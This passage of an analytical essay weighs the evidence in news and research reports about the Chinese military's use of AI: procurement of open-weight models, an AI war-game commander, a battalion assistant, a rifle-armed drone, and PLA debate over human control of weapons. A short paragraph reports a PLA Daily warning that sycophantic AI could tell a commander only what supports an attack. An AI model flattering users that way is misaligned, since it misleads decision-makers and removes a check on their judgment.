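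Two other examples in AsiaOne's copy are about distillation in general and mention no American model. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyze live video after losing contact with its operators. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines. These papers do little to support the headline, but they offer some evidence from outside Chen's feed that the PLA's own researchers are working on drones.

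The New York Times published its review on November 23, 2026. According to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), the paper's chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, read more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found a recurring fear that AI could help American forces find, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles before China can use them. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, far fewer than the United States, and its deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back.

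Two researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Their forecast is good evidence of what worries people at the PLA's leading research institute, though not of how fast the United States could decide.

China's fear of losing its deterrent also helps to explain the procurement requests. Satellites would be among the main tools for finding missile launchers on land, and American submarines could hunt China's missile-carrying submarines. China could equally want to blind the satellites and detect the submarines to prepare for an attack on Taiwan or to protect its deterrent, and the requests alone don't show which motive is stronger. But its interest isn't purely defensive. Stanciuc also noted that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defenses.

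Reading 80 or 100 papers protects a reporter from being misled by a single bad one, and that risk is the main weakness of the stories about Baidu and the cable cutter. But it doesn't make the papers a representative sample. Cheung's collection was about distillation and Buckley's story was about nuclear weapons, so neither can show what share of Chinese military research deals with its subject. Chen's feed can't show this either.

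### Commercial models in the PLA

The procurement records also show how military-civil fusion works in practice. According to Probasco and colleagues, China's state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop the technology that intelligentization requires. The PLA has advertised openly, even for quite sensitive products, probably because it wants bids from companies that have never worked for it. Yet many requests are open only to firms that have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest ones. This fits Tang's account of a military that wants civilian technology but makes it hard for civilian companies to supply it.

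More recent evidence comes from a US congressional investigation. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on Chinese AI models. It is mostly about American companies that use them, as the title of the press release makes plain: House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen want tighter restrictions on those models, which gives them a reason to stress any link to the PLA. But they also collected purchasing records that carry the story past 2024, where CSET's data ends. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of them:

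- In October 2024, the PLA sought the GLM models of the Beijing company Zhipu for an office network, where staff could adapt them.
- In January 2026, it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May 2026, it asked for comments on a project to write software and build AI agents with four Chinese model families, all running on an internal network without internet access.
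- In July 2026, it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records, and DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practice on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack".

The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. But the records, like CSET's and Reuters', indicate that the PLA wants models it can run on its own machines, out of reach of the companies that made them. Together, these records support that finding more firmly than any single notice could, but it does not appear in Chen's 50 stories.

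It also weakens the case that these companies are working with the military. DeepSeek, Qwen and the others are open-weight models. Their developers publish the numerical values learned in training, which anyone can download, and may never know who did. Airbnb told the committees that it ran customized versions of Qwen for customer support on computers in the United States. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had not paid or signed an agreement with any Chinese developer. The PLA can likewise use Qwen without dealing with Alibaba, its developer.

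A purchase is stronger evidence of a link to a model's developer than a download, but the seller may not be the developer. A server maker could fill the January order without help from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The PLA requests that CSET studied also sought advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, but that isn't evidence that either American company cooperates with the Chinese military. The same is true of the American models in Reuters' examples. Chinese researchers used Claude even though Anthropic said it doesn't offer commercial access to it in China. The same standard of proof should apply to Chinese developers, although Beijing puts more pressure on them than on American ones. The Baidu scare began when a newspaper treated the use of a product as a partnership.

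Knowing cooperation would require more, such as a contract to adapt a model for a military unit or engineers helping to install it. Zhipu comes closest. The US already restricts exports to the company through the Commerce Department's Entity List, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in the joint report. According to IANS, the committees found that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is understood to include cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

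The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but they did not report what anyone discussed. Officers might visit a software company to see a demonstration, negotiate a purchase or plan joint work. Demonstrations alone are less likely to explain repeated visits. Together with the 2024 notice for GLM, the visits are stronger evidence against Zhipu than anything in the records on DeepSeek or Alibaba. The committees also prepared a classified annex, so they may know more about the visits than they have published.

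## How much control do humans keep over military AI in these reports?

Human control means that a person has both the authority and the practical ability to approve, change or stop what a machine does. A military can keep control of one job and give it up in another. The PLA could, for example, forbid software to command troops but let a drone fire on its own. Chen's newspaper has published stories about using AI to command, to advise a commander and to fire a weapon, and the evidence differs a lot among these uses.

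### The AI commander

In June 2024, Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* described a "virtual commander" at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. The AI had "supreme command authority", but only in computer war games.

The PLA uses simulations to test its plans for a war over Taiwan or the South China Sea. When something unexpected happens in a simulated campaign, a senior commander has to decide what to do next, but few senior commanders have time to sit through many war games. The research team, led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing, built an AI substitute. Casawi's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a close retelling of Chen's story, explains that the AI searches its memory for similar situations and quickly settles on a plan that is good enough rather than the best possible,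 as people tend to do under pressure. The researchers can adjust its personality, and they limit its memory so that it forgets things as a human would.

The machine's forgetfulness makes more sense in a model of a general than in a replacement for one. Planners can run the same campaign many times, with bold and cautious commanders, to see whether the plan works under both. The title of the paper Chen may have used, *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, fits this reading better than his headline does. Jia's team described these war games as "human-out-of-the-loop", meaning that no person takes part, which is probably accurate, unlike a similar claim in the Baidu story.

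The story gained details as outlets repeated it. Casawi's version contrasts two Mao-era generals, the daring Peng Dehuai and the careful Lin Biao, to illustrate how commanders differ. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that the software has "various avatars" that mimic such generals.

Chen began by writing that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. He cited the rule "The Party commands the gun", under which only the Central Military Commission can mobilize the PLA. The rule is much older than military AI and is meant to keep generals obedient. It implies that no machine could send the PLA to war, but it doesn't settle how much a general may delegate to software once the Commission has given its orders, or whether a drone may choose its own target.

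Chen also wrote that forward units, "including drones and robotic dogs", were gaining more freedom of movement "and the power to fire", while people kept command at headquarters. This would be the most important claim in the story if it had good evidence behind it, but Chen didn't tie it to any particular weapon, unit or test. EurAsian Times attributes a milder forecast to Jia's team, that such machines will move more freely in the future, and doesn't mention firing. "The power to fire" could also mean only that the drone carries a gun, which a soldier fires by remote control.

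### The battalion assistant

In April 2026 the newspaper reported on an AI agent that works alongside the commander of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. Nothing confirms that Chen wrote the story, so it's best attributed to the newspaper. The opening, as reproduced in 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, says the Chinese military has "reportedly deployed" the agent, but the scene it describes is set in a command tent "during a simulated amphibious assault".

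CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) gives a fuller account of the research, which Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology and colleagues published in *Command Control & Simulation* on March 12, 2026. Their software uses large language models to combine battlefield reports, pick out the most urgent ones and show the commander what information is still missing. In a simulated beach landing, the researchers compared it with five military experts who had served an average of 12 years.

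The story's two main figures are harder to interpret than they look. In CW Pakistan's headline, the AI beats human commanders by 43% in decision speed, but in the text it helps them, allowing "the command team to act 43 percent faster than before". The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* also reports a contest, but it seems likelier that the AI helped commanders, since its designers built it as an assistant. "43% faster" is ambiguous too. A decision that used to take ten minutes could now take 5.7 minutes if the time fell by 43%, or about seven if the speed rose by 43%. The figure also doesn't measure whether the decisions were any good.

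The second figure is that the AI recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy while the enemy was jamming communications. CW Pakistan takes this to mean that the AI remembered the data, but in AI research "recall" is the share of relevant items that a system finds. If Huang's team used the word that way, the software found over 90% of the important items and may have missed the rest. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so software that marked every message as vital would score 100% without helping a commander tell which messages mattered.

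CW Pakistan reports that the team had built the assistant into a command platform "capable of supporting battalion-level operations". This goes well beyond entering three prompts into Ernie, but it isn't evidence that any battalion uses the assistant, so The Defense Post's word, "testing", is safer than "deployed".

The PLA does use AI in training. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026), a report for PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper, describes a drill at a Rocket Force brigade that had added AI to its training simulator. An unidentified aircraft approached at an altitude of 1,000 meters. The commander judged it a serious threat, put the unit on alert and ordered it to jam the aircraft's data link. When the jamming failed, an armed vehicle tracked the target while software corrected the aim for wind, humidity and the target's movement. AI also controlled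 the enemy side, and afterward the brigade used it to identify teams that had reacted slowly. PLA Daily chooses what to show its readers and may have emphasized the commander's role partly for their benefit, but the brigade is real and a human gave the orders.

Even software that only gives advice can weaken human control. In August 2026 the newspaper reported on an "intelligent strike planning system" for mass air strikes. Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) describes it as a tool that helps commanders and pilots prioritize targets and allocate resources. A pilot with very little time may accept the target at the top of the list. The pilot would still have the authority to refuse, but little basis for doing so. The PLA's procurement requests show that it wants many such tools.

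### The drone with a rifle

Chen's *Chinese army rifle-wielding drone gets 100% hit rate* (2026) describes a physical test in which a drone fired 20 bullets at a board 50 centimeters square, about the size of a person's chest. Half of the bullets landed within 11 centimeters. RBC-Ukraine's *Chinese drone scores 100% hits in military tests* (2026) names the developers as Wuhan Guide Infrared, a maker of thermal cameras, and the PLA's Army Special Operations Academy. They published the results in the *Journal of Gun Launch and Control*.

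Hitting the board from 100 meters is impressive engineering, because a hovering drone has to keep its aim within about 0.14 degrees of the center and recover from the recoil before the next shot. But 20 shots are a small sample. A drone that normally hits 86% of the time would have about a 5% chance of hitting with all 20. The tests also took place under favorable conditions. Donlon (2026) calls them "controlled live-fire trials" in *Armed drone achieves perfect accuracy in Chinese military tests*.

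The hit rate doesn't show who was in control. A soldier could have watched the drone's video, aimed the rifle and fired it remotely, or marked the board as the target and left the aiming to software. The drone could also have found the board and fired by itself, though a test with a single, obvious target would be little evidence that it could tell a soldier from a farmer. Any of these could produce 20 hits, and none of the three news accounts gives evidence for one over the others. The test is good evidence that the PLA wants accurate armed drones, but it provides no evidence that the PLA lets them decide whom to shoot.

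### What PLA writers want humans to decide

Chen's contrast between armed machines at the front and people at headquarters has a parallel in PLA writing. Iida's *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* describes a 2019 PLA Daily article in which Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences divided decisions into three levels.

| Level | Typical decisions | Role for AI |
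|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets and permitting attacks | Can take command in air, missile and network defense, but not when the situation is complex or politically sensitive |
| Campaign | Planning operations and allocating resources | Can take over some of the authority |
| Strategic | Starting and ending combat; using weapons that cause mass casualties | Assists, while humans make the final decision |

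Under this scheme, the decision to fire is among the first the PLA would hand to a machine. Yuan and colleagues thought humans react too slowly for some kinds of defense, and that the transfer of authority was already speeding up. Li Minghai of the National Defense University went further, imagining that AI might one day make strategic decisions with no human involvement.

Li was in the minority. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020. Most of the writers wanted humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, but to exert only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. A few expected machines to replace people entirely because war would become too fast and complex for humans.

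PLA Daily has since sounded more cautious. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a PLA Daily article on December 31, 2024, called for AI to remain "a tool guided by human judgment". It argued that commanders should make the final decisions because AI can't explain its reasoning or take responsibility for mistakes, and noted that even autonomous missile defense usually depends on a human for the last decision. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to give AI command of missile defense. The two articles disagree less than they seem to, though, because the 2024 article favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", and executing a plan could include choosing a target and firing at it.

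The cautious view appears repeatedly in PLA Daily. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for phrases that give the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander. He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share affirming human authority rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Lim cautions that the counts show what the institution has authorized, not what officers privately believe. They also can't show what a drone's software permits.

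In June 2026, PLA Daily warned about AI that tells users what they want to hear, Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. People help train these models by rating their answers, and they tend to rate agreement highly. A commander who already favors an attack might therefore get an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives. The commander would still make the final decision, but the software would no longer be a check on it. The Baidu experiment had a related flaw, since Ernie's prediction largely repeated the researchers' own assumptions.

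### What China tells other countries

China's public statements also favor human control. On March 11, 2026, its defense ministry warned against using AI for battlefield decisions that involve lethal force, according to *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026). The ministry was responding to a question about the Pentagon and reports of American AI use in operations related to Venezuela and Iran. Morris and colleagues call the criticism hypocritical because the PLA is developing similar capabilities. That seems a little harsh, since a country can consistently build military AI and object to letting machines decide whom to kill. But the ministry had an obvious reason to sound strict while criticizing a rival, so its statement is weak evidence of how China will behave.

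China has submitted papers to the United Nations that support regulating military AI, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan judged in 2021 that it backed only limited arms control for autonomous weapons. The definition China offered at UN talks in 2018 helps explain why. It described such weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout a task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by themselves. Very few weapons would meet all five conditions. A rifle drone that picked its own targets would not count as long as somebody could switch it off. The ministry's 2026 statement is broader, but the ministry made it in answer to a question, not as a treaty proposal.

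The position on nuclear weapons is clearer. In Peru in November 2024, Xi and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use them. Biden has since left office, and no inspections back up the two leaders' statement. Xi also gave up little by agreeing, because the Party would hardly give that decision to software anyway. The agreement does not cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response. Such software could matter greatly if AI shortens the time for nuclear decisions as much as some PLA researchers fear.

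### Why keep humans in charge?

The Party's authority is probably the main reason humans keep control at the top. Leaders who don't let their generals act independently are unlikely to let a machine do so. They have less reason to care whether a person or a machine aims a rifle, unless the shot could start a war. A drone that fired on an American ship by mistake would be a political problem as well as a tactical one, which may be why Yuan and colleagues made an exception for politically sensitive cases.

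Unreliable AI is a reason for caution at every level. Morris and colleagues note that some PLA writers fear a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or unexplained decisions destroy soldiers' trust in the system and then in their commanders. Legal and ethical objections should last longer than this argument, which gets weaker as the software improves. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found Chinese writers worrying that AI would kill civilians, that operators would become numb to killing, and that nobody would be accountable, but the restrictions these writers proposed were very limited.

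Doubts about officers' skill, on the other hand, favor giving AI more control. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) is named after a Chinese term for the complacency of an army that hasn't fought a major war in decades. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim thinks Xi hopes AI will compensate for commanders he doesn't trust. This is plausible, but there's little direct evidence for it. None of the 52 articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey proposed using AI to make up for poor officers, although the PLA openly criticizes its officers and has a slogan, the "five incapables", for those who can't judge a situation or make decisions. Jia's team built its AI commander because senior officers were too busy, not because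 they were incompetent. The purges have presumably made the shortage of senior officers worse.

There's better evidence that speed matters. Dong Jianmin, another writer Iida cites, argued that a commander without AI would make decisions too late for them to be useful. The battalion assistant is one response, and it leaves the decision with a person. In missile defense, there may not be time for a person to decide, and an operator with two seconds to press "approve" isn't exercising much judgment.

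Jamming is the hardest problem for anyone who wants a human to approve each shot. If the rifle drone lost its radio link, it could fly home, wait for the signal to return, or carry on alone. Only carrying on alone would let it keep fighting, but the operator could then no longer stop an attack. The PLA has reason to plan for this, since Chinese researchers put so much effort into jamming other people's signals. The National University of Defense Technology's compact image model, which lets a drone go on analyzing video after it loses contact, is part of what such a drone would need. The software could still hold fire until a human reconnected.
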